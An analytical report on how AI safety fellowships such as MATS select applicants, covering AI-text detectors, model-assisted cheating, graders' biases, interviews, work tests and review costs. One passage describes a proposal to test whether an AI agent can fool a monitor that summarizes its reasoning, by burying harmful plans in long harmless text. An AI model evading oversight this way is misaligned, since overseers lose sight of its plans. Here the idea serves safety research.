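| Text | Number analyzed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Governance questions | 347 | 51% |
| Policy & Strategy questions | 407 | 43% |
| Empirical questions | 1,588 | 35% |
| Reasons for the top three risks | 1,977 | 22% |
| Writing samples | 685 | 9% |

The share ranged from 33% to 51% for individual track questions, and was 7% for one writing sample and 12% for the other. Applicants had probably written most of the samples earlier and for other readers, and some may predate ChatGPT, whereas they had to answer the track questions from scratch before a deadline. People who chose several tracks may also have had a model answer the extra questions, which would help explain the higher shares in the two smaller tracks.

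### What a flag proves

The AI detector Pangram seems to rarely mistake text that a person wrote without help for AI writing. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, tested it on essays that graduates in Ghana submitted for a teaching fellowship in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed. About 96% scored below 0.01 and none scored above 0.44. English was probably a second language for nearly all of these writers, so writing in a second language doesn't seem to cause false positives.

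People who write their own answer and then ask a model to improve the English are harder to judge. MATS warns that Pangram may flag them, especially if English isn't their first language. This matters a lot for a proposal question, because the idea could be entirely theirs.

A made-up example shows how large this group could be. Of 2,000 applicants, 600 have a model write an answer, 400 only have one polished, and 1,000 use no model. The detector flags 90% of the first 600, half of the 400 and 1% of the rest. That makes 750 flagged applicants, about as many as MATS had. Of those, 10 used no model and 200 only had one polish their writing. A program that treated every flag as proof of cheating would wrongly accuse these 210 people, more than a quarter of everyone flagged.

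Pangram flagged as model-written the reasons that 430 MATS applicants gave for their top three risks. Streams ranked 5.1% of these applicants, compared with 9.7% of the 1,546 whose reasons scored 0. Mentors may have recognized the style and disliked it, or the model-written reasons may have been bland. The flagged applicants also had lower composite scores (1.47 on average, compared with 1.69), so another possibility is that people with weaker records use models more. MATS could partly separate these explanations by comparing flagged and unflagged applicants with the same composite score.

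MATS's figures suggest that most of the effect remained after the earlier stages, although MATS writes that those stages absorbed most of it. When MATS used each person's highest detector score to predict who would be ranked, the AUC was 0.574 for the whole pool and 0.552 among Empirical applicants who reached the streams, so about 70% of the small advantage over chance remained.

Because most people's highest score was close to either 0 or 1, the first of these AUCs implies that roughly 23% of ranked applicants had a flagged answer, compared with about 38% of the others. If MATS had rejected everyone with a flagged answer, the streams would have lost nearly a quarter of the people they wanted.

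### High scores on the research-taste test

The 24 people whom MATS marked as cheating on the research-taste test averaged 64.2 points. Honest test-takers averaged 64.4 at the top level and 53.2 at the next. A model's help was therefore enough to match the best applicants, even though the test used an invented scenario.

Streams ranked three of the 24 and showed interest in ten, the same rates as for people at the bottom level. But if mentors had trusted the scores, these 24 could have made up almost a third of the top scorers. MATS doesn't say how it caught them. Anyone it missed would still be in the top level, with the best chance of being ranked.

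MATS accused 6% of test takers of cheating, far below the 37% of applicants who had an answer flagged. MATS may have wanted stronger evidence before making an accusation, or people may have been more honest on a test than on a form.

### Graders who suspect a model

Awuah and colleagues also studied how people grade model-written answers. The fellowship in Ghana asked applicants for six essays on subjects such as their motivation and leadership experience. In spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, 60% of the 697 applicants in the study sent at least one essay that Pangram identified as model-written, and 32% sent entirely model-written applications. The model-written essays were longer and less likely to include details such as the applicant's university.

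Human graders scored model-written essays about 10% higher than other essays. GPT-4, grading the same essays with the same criteria, scored them 13% higher. The human graders became more skeptical as they read more applications, and the gap in their scores halved, even though nobody had told them to consider whether applicants had used a model.

Awuah and colleagues randomly chose whose grades would decide which applicants went through to an assessment day. There, different assessors, who didn't know how the essays had scored, watched the applicants teach a mock lesson, solve a problem and work in a group, and interviewed them. The table shows roughly how many applicants in each group ended up with an offer:

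| Who set the essay grade | Application entirely model-written | Other applications |
|---|---|---|
| Graders alone | 20% | 21% |
| Graders who saw GPT-4's grade | 16% | 29% |
| GPT-4 alone | 43% | 37% |

GPT-4 passed 93% of applicants, while graders working alone passed 59%, so the bottom row is the best guide to how applicants do when almost everyone gets through. In that row, people who had relied entirely on a model did about as well on the day as everyone else. There were only about 60 of them, so the gap between 43% and 37% could easily be chance.

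In the middle row, graders often ignored GPT-4's suggestion, and more often for model-written essays. Far fewer of the applicants who submitted these essays received offers, although the bottom row shows no evidence that they were worse. This should worry MATS, which says its own "implicit penalty" for model-written text "seems to work". MATS judged the penalty by which applicants the streams ranked, and hasn't reported whether people with flagged answers performed worse as fellows.

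Help from a model may matter more on questions that ask for research ideas than in essays about motivation, because coming up with the idea is part of what the mentor wants to test. A teacher who gets help describing a philosophy of education, by contrast, may still teach well.

People also can't reliably spot model-written text in a short reading. For *Re-evaluating the role of personal statements in pediatric residency admissions*, Curry, Kirpalani and colleagues (2025) took 30 real statements by doctors applying to train in pediatrics and had ChatGPT write a new version of each from its main points. Four faculty members guessed the source correctly 59% of the time, barely better than chance, and the two sets received similar scores. A mentor guessing whether a model wrote a 300-word answer is probably not much more accurate, so an unwritten penalty for suspected model use partly punishes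 people for their style.

### What cheap writing did to job applications

The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that employers can identify able candidates from an action that able people find easier than others do. A carefully tailored job application can work this way, because someone who understands the job needs less effort to write it.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tested whether language models had broken this signal on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short coding jobs. Before the models became common, making an application one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who sent more tailored applications were also more likely to complete the job. Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted who would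 complete the job.

Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data and an economic model to simulate a market where written applications carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed these results in the real market.

In the simulation, employers lost little because they hired weaker workers at lower wages. A fellowship usually pays everyone the same stipend, so it would save nothing by choosing weaker people. But it can also learn more about applicants from their code, publications and references than employers could from Freelancer.com profiles, which explained only about 3% of the differences in workers' ability.

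Falling back on records would hurt the people whom open-ended questions were meant to help. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform, which introduced a tool for writing applications in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%, while the correlation between a worker's reputation score and hearing back rose by 22%. Tailoring became a weaker signal even in applications written without the tool, and it weakened more among experienced employers. Cui and colleagues point out that the shift may favor established workers over newcomers. In a fellowship, applicants without publications would also lose out, including those who wrote every word themselves.

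*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments in hiring and startup investing in which applicants' access to ChatGPT made evaluators 4–9% less accurate, but more accurate about applicants from non-English-speaking countries. Awkward English may have been hiding good candidates. If so, a ban on polishing answers with a model would bring that problem back.

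*Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models helped weaker applicants most with their cover letters but didn't get them more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. In a research proposal, the standard passage is the opening about why AI oversight matters. A grader who skips that opening and looks at the choice of comparison and the result that would change the candidate's mind gives less credit for the part that models write most easily.

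### How good are a model's research ideas?

In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two model-written proposals in a real selection round for projects in the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. The other proposals came from researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The people choosing the projects weren't told that a model had written two of the proposals, and none of them noticed.

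One proposal came last. The other came 37th out of 74 in a field of professional researchers' ideas, a result most fellowship applicants would be happy with.

The last-placed proposal was for a project to get models to write out reasoning that reflects how they reach an answer. The plan was to sort possible changes to the reasoning's format into categories, then test them on existing benchmarks and see whether they worked in combination. In later instructions to the model that wrote TASTE's proposals, Baig and colleagues warned against inventing categories to organize ideas, calling this the most damaging habit of such proposals.

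The better proposal was to test whether an AI agent could fool a second model that summarizes the agent's reasoning for human overseers. One suggested attack was to bury harmful plans in long stretches of harmless text, similar to the invented proposal about sabotage in long transcripts. It included the caveat that failed attacks would be hard to interpret, because the summaries might be robust or the attacks might just have been bad. A grader looking for a clear question, a concrete first step and some thought about negative results would have found all three.

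Two proposals are too few to show how good models are on average, and researchers chose these two from 40 that the model wrote. One researcher narrowed the 40 to three, and the other two researchers picked the final pair and made small changes to the style. A newcomer might have chosen worse ones. Baig and colleagues think the result reflects both real ability in the models and the limits of reviewers who have at most 30 minutes per proposal. Fellowship graders usually have less time.

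In a direct comparison, longer model-written proposals and paraphrased human ones each won about half the time. But reviewers agreed with one another only about half the time, so the comparison could have missed a real difference in either direction.

A model's research idea can score well with reviewers and still not work. Reviewers rated model-written ideas above human-written ones, but that advantage disappeared when Si and colleagues paid researchers to carry out the ideas. A candidate admitted for such an idea might therefore start the fellowship with a disappointing project, though many mentors would replace it anyway.

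Candidates could also use a language model to answer prediction questions. In Wen and colleagues' test, a system built on a 2025 model picked the better-performing method more often than the experts' majority vote did.

### Ban, disclose or allow

Some organizations outside AI safety have set rules for how applicants can use AI. Axiom Maths' *Using AI in applications policy* bans applicants from using AI to write answers or complete assessments, but lets them use it for feedback on their writing. Unidata, a US program that supplies weather and climate data, compares acceptable use to discussing ideas with a colleague or asking someone to proofread in its *Guidelines for the Use of AI Tools in Application Materials*. Both say they may run AI detectors on the answers. Detectors may flag polished answers as well as model-written ones, so applicants who follow these rules could still come under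 suspicion. Unidata says it may send flagged applications for extra review, which is safer than rejecting them automatically.

A rule against any use of models is clearer, but it is hard to enforce and rewards people who break it without getting caught. Judging by MATS's figures, many people seem to ignore such rules, although some of the flagged applicants may have thought editing was allowed. MATS suggests a more explicit policy, which it expects would be fairer and might put people off.

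Asking applicants to disclose their use of models has a different weakness, because applicants who admit using them have something to lose. Recruiters in the study of cover letters put more value on strong human-written letters once they knew that applicants were using models. Caltech's *Undergraduate and Graduate Admissions AI Policy* deals with this by asking applicants whether AI helped them and never showing the answer to the people who read applications. The university could use the answers to learn how common AI use is, but readers can't use them to judge an essay.

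The *AI and LLM Usage Policy* of TARDIS, an open-source astronomy project, requires contributors to disclose their use of AI and be able to explain any code that a model wrote. Failing either requirement means instant disqualification. The second requirement is more useful for research proposals. A candidate who can't explain why the experiment includes the clean transcripts probably didn't think of including them, and a mentor can find that out without an AI detector.

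Neel Nanda went further and strongly recommended that applicants in his 2025 round use language models for code, writing or anything else, because he wanted to see how well they would do research with the tools they would have in practice. He held them responsible for the quality of the result and said he would reject write-ups that read like careless model output.

Some evidence suggests that people differ in how well they use a model's draft. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found that most workers sent the tool's text with little or no editing. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer editing, the chance of an offer rose by 0.29 percentage points, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for such applications. Workers may have edited more when a job suited them, so editing may not have caused the whole increase.

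The case for allowing models is stronger for a long task like Nanda's, which produces code and results that the grader can inspect. With a 300-word answer, the grader sees only the final text. A careful researcher who rejected nine of a model's ideas and rewrote the tenth may submit an answer very similar to one that a lucky applicant copied on the first try.

A program could ask to see more of the process, with a question such as "Use any model you like to produce ten experiments on whether monitors miss sabotage in long transcripts. Submit all ten, pick one, and explain what is wrong with the one you nearly chose." This would test judgment about ideas more than the ability to produce them. The TASTE results suggest that models are still poor at predicting which proposals experienced researchers prefer, so an applicant who left the choice to a model would gain little.

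But the researchers in that study barely agreed with one another either, so a mentor couldn't safely grade the choice itself. The explanation is easier to grade. If a candidate rejects an experiment because it has no measure of false alarms, the mentor can check whether that is true. A model could also write the explanation, so the question would work best if the mentor planned to discuss the answer with the candidate later.

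## Would an interview or a short research task show more?

An interview can show a mentor how an applicant handles an unexpected question, and a research task can show how they handle an experiment that fails. A written answer shows neither, but reading one takes much less time.

### What interviewers ask

Most MATS streams interview candidates in the final stages, according to MATS. One candidate for MATS 6.0, in summer 2024, said that twelve mentors invited them to an interview and five accepted them, which was unusual for that round. Most of the interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and one lasted 75.

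Mentors most often asked for research ideas on a question they were planning to study, such as how to make models more honest. They often followed up with questions that made the candidate develop an idea more concretely. They asked less often about career plans and practical arrangements, and even less often about the technical side of machine learning. Nobody asked for a formula or for a story about overcoming a challenge. Some mentors asked nothing and just offered to answer the candidate's questions.

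The candidate had prepared by reading each mentor's past papers closely, but later thought it would have been better to practice coming up with ideas and follow-up experiments. Some mentors had moved on to unrelated subjects. The applicant who joined OpenAI's stream in 2026 also regretted reading the interviewer's papers, which never came up (*My MATS 11.0 application experience*).

Follow-up questions can show whether someone understands their own proposal. For the invented plan to pad transcripts with harmless steps from other tasks, a mentor could ask, "If the monitor misses more sabotage, how will you know whether the length or the odd-looking steps caused it?" A candidate who understands the experiment might suggest padding half the transcripts with steps from the same task instead. If the monitor did equally badly on both halves, the odd-looking steps probably weren't the cause.

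An interviewer can also see how many ideas a candidate has, and this number was weakly linked to later research activity in Frederiksen and Ward's study.

Interviews are harder to fake than essays, though a candidate on a video call could read a language model's suggestions from another window. Interviewers can also mistake poor preparation for cheating. When the OpenAI interviewer brought up the applicant's written answer, the applicant was "caught a bit flat-footed" because they hadn't reviewed it. An interviewer who suspected that a model had written the answer might have taken this as proof.

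That interview lasted 25 minutes and began with a presentation on a paper that the applicant had received the day before. The applicant spent about ten hours preparing and thought the presentation went better than the discussion. Mentors who want to see unprepared thinking should give the discussion more weight.

The two applicants disagreed about how much written answers matter. The 2024 candidate answered questions for 13 mentors and got interviews with only three of them. They also got an offer from a mentor whose questions they hadn't had time to answer. The 2026 applicant thought their essay got them the interview. One possible explanation is that the mentors asked about previous AI safety research, which only the 2024 candidate had done.

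### Twelve hours on a research problem

Neel Nanda chooses people for his MATS interpretability stream without interviewing them. In his 2025 round, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They could spend up to two more hours on an executive summary to go with their write-up. Nanda suggested a long list of problems and let people study beforehand for as long as they liked without counting that time.

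Nanda wrote that he values clear writing, technical skill, truth-seeking, skepticism, pragmatism and good taste, which he defined as choosing interesting problems and making good decisions. Some of these are hard to judge from a proposal. Suppose an applicant finds a pattern of activity in a model that seems to mark false statements. In a proposal, they could promise to check whether the pattern only reflects sentence length, but in the research task they have to run the check. If length explains the pattern, they must decide whether to report that, look for a better pattern or change the question, and Nanda can see what they choose.

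The task also tests skills that a mentor can't easily supply. Nanda describes his main role as lending fellows his research taste, for instance by helping them choose or abandon a problem. Fellows do the daily coding themselves, and a proposal shows almost nothing about how well they code.

About 32 applicants then go on to a paid five-week online trial, with three weeks of part-time preparation and two weeks of full-time research in pairs. Nanda chooses about eight of them for the 12-week program, based largely on the two-week project. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, gave the same numbers for the following round.

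Nanda says he designed the task to find the most promising people, including those without strong credentials. Five of his eight fellows in cohort 8.0 had little experience of this kind of interpretability research, and his last four cohorts included seven undergraduates and two quantitative traders. Nearly all of his recent fellows published a paper at a major machine-learning conference. That may partly reflect his supervision, since he heads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, and there is no comparison with the people he turned down. He also calls his assessment "super noisy".

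An applicant can cheat by spending 40 hours and reporting 12, and Nanda can't easily check. Someone with free evenings can study for weeks beforehand, while someone with a demanding job or small children may not manage even 12 hours. Nanda encourages applicants to use language models, so getting help from one isn't cheating. A friend could still do the work, but this would probably become obvious during the paid trial.

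Most applicants are rejected after spending the 12 hours. Nanda tries to make the time useful anyway, and says some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed the task so much that they decided on a research career. Applicants who reach the trial benefit more. In cohort 8.0, five people who went no further with Nanda found other MATS mentors, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their projects.

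### Nanda's trainees and the central screen

For summer 2026, 23 of Nanda's trainees also went through MATS's central selection process, which allows a rare comparison between his judgment and the composite score. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, streams ranked eight (57%) of the 14 trainees who failed the second stage and five (56%) of the nine who passed.

The most likely explanation is that Nanda ranked his own trainees, since he runs a separate process and didn't need MATS to advance them. In that case the figures show only that his rankings differed from the composite. Rankings by other streams would be better evidence, but MATS doesn't report them separately. Streams ranked 13 of the 23 trainees and Nanda had only about eight places, so other streams may have ranked some of the 13, unless he also ranked people for a waiting list.

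MATS concludes that the composite "correctly identified" the 14 as below the bar, because their scores were clearly lower. But the low scores can't show that the composite judged these people correctly. To find out, MATS would need to compare how the two groups performed as fellows, though the groups would be very small.

### A five-hour engineering test

Mentors from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organizations share MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, which uses a shorter and more uniform task. The stream describes the ideal fellow as "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly". Fellows get about a week to try out projects that researchers pitch before stating their preferences, so the mentors have less need than most to see a proposal from applicants.

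In summer 2026 the stream's reviewers looked at about 600 applicants and sent a five-hour research-engineering test to between 80 and 112 of them. The 87 who completed it all did the same task, which made their results much easier to compare than 87 projects on different subjects would have been.

Candidates' test scores barely tracked their composites, but the stream clearly gave the test weight. The six people it made offers to averaged 31.8 points on the test, while the 80 it rejected afterward averaged 22.2. Their average composites were much closer, at 2.87 and 2.72. Of the 80 rejected, 23 were ranked by at least one stream, presumably for projects that needed different skills.

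MATS also compared the test with each part of the composite. Software-engineering grades had the strongest correlation, at 0.15, which could easily be chance. People with higher mathematics grades were less likely to score above the median (AUC 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.46). Selection may explain this, because people with weak engineering skills could reach the streams if their mathematics was strong, just as fellows with poor coding scores may have had other strengths.

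The test may have measured something the composite missed, but the 87 were a narrow group, and MATS has no data on whether the test predicts good research.

Take-home engineering tests are vulnerable to coding assistants, which can do a lot of routine work. MATS gave its autumn 2026 applicants a coding test that included an AI assistant, so everyone had access to the same help. One applicant found it "frustratingly stupid" and scored 435 out of 600, apparently near the bottom of the range, but still got a place in the OpenAI stream.

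### How well these methods work in other jobs

For decades, psychologists have measured how well hiring methods predict job performance, usually by validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance. Researchers adjust this correlation upward because the people hired have a narrower range of scores than the whole group of applicants.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, showed that many of these adjustments were too large. About 80% of the studies tested current employees, who had usually been hired by some other method, so their scores varied only slightly less than applicants' scores. Researchers had still applied corrections taken from studies of applicants. Without the excess correction, the estimate for work samples, in which candidates do a piece of the job, fell from 0.54 to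 0.33.

The table gives figures from their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The third column gives the validity that a method exceeds in about 90% of settings. The last column converts the average validity into the chance that the higher-scoring of two candidates does the job better, using the formula for agreement between graders.

| Method | Average validity | Exceeded in about 90% of settings | Chance of picking the better of two |
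|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.18 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.23 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.21 | 61% |
| Situational judgment test | 0.26 | 0.13 | 58% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | −0.01 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | −0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers against a guide. Some of the interviews in the 2024 account were little more than conversations, and each mentor chose different subjects. If research fellowships are like other jobs, mentors could make their interviews much more informative by asking every candidate for ideas on the same problem and deciding in advance what a good answer would contain.

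Research tasks and take-home tests are work samples. Their average validity is lower than that of structured interviews but varies less between settings, so they are less likely to be useless in a particular program. In a situational judgment test, candidates are given a situation at work and say what they would do, so it is the closest match for a critique question or MATS's research-taste test. Proposal questions have no obvious counterpart.

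These estimates are for jobs in general, and nobody has made similar ones for AI safety fellowships. Sackett and colleagues also warn that work samples don't suit jobs where people learn the skills after they are hired, which is a serious objection to using them in programs that accept newcomers. Nanda lets applicants study first, which partly turns the task into a test of how quickly they learn.

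None of the methods is accurate alone. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every combination of one to five common methods, and the average was 0.47. This supports combining several kinds of evidence, but each one adds to the cost.

### Reviewing 2,200 applicants

The cost of each method depends on some assumptions. Reviewers spend six minutes on a written answer, as the graders in TASTE did, 15 on a take-home test and 30 on a research write-up. An interview takes 45 minutes of a mentor's time, including preparation and notes. Applicants spend 90 minutes on a written answer, two hours on an interview and preparing for it, five hours on a take-home test and 14 on a research task with a summary. If all 2,200 applicants did each one once, the totals would be:

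| Method | Reviewers' hours | Applicants' hours |
|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 220 | 3,300 |
| Take-home test | 550 | 11,000 |
| Research task | 1,100 | 30,800 |
| Interview | 1,650 | 4,400 |

Research tasks mainly take up applicants' time. Applicants would spend 30,800 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work, and about 95% of them would be rejected. If reviewers first spent five minutes on each summary, then half an hour on each submission in the best quarter, they would need about 460 hours instead of 1,100.

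Interviews mainly take up mentors' time. Splitting 1,650 hours among the 100 mentors of summer 2026 would give each about two working days of interviews. But mentors want to interview for their own projects, and the applicants who reached the streams that summer applied to about 11 of them each. If every stream had interviewed all its applicants, the interviews would have taken nearly 6,900 hours, even after MATS had rejected almost two-thirds of the pool.

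Programs save time by using the quickest methods first. Suppose two people read every written answer, the best 500 applicants take the take-home test, and mentors interview the best 150. Reviewers would spend about 680 hours, compared with 2,640 if everyone went through all three steps. Applicants would spend about 6,100 hours instead of 18,700. MATS follows a similar order in its winter 2027 round.

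The drawback is that most applicants are rejected on the least informative evidence, before anyone sees them do any research. If the written answer has a validity of 0.3, about that of a work sample, and the program keeps the top 500, only about 45% of the best 5% of applicants would reach the take-home test. Choosing 500 people at random would keep 23% of them.

A program can reduce these losses by offering other ways in. Anyone willing to spend 12 hours can apply to Nanda's stream without first passing the central screen. In summer 2026, MATS also sent 14 people to the streams because their coding scores were in the top 10%, even though they had missed the composite bar. Streams ranked five of them (36%), compared with 19% of all Empirical applicants at that stage.

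MATS says this route added clear value, because streams ranked none of the 14 regular entrants with the lowest composites. But those 14 averaged 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 4, which looks more like missing grades than weak applicants. The people with high coding scores averaged 2.55, slightly above the 2.46 average for the whole stage, so it is odd that they fell below the cutoff. A scoring fault might explain this as well as hidden talent does.

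A program could estimate how many strong candidates it loses by giving the next test to a few of the people it was about to reject. If it gave the take-home test to 50 of the 1,700 people cut at the first step, chosen at random, reviewers would need only about 12 more hours. If five of the 50 scored high enough for an interview, then probably around 170 of the 1,700 would too, which is more people than the program planned to interview.
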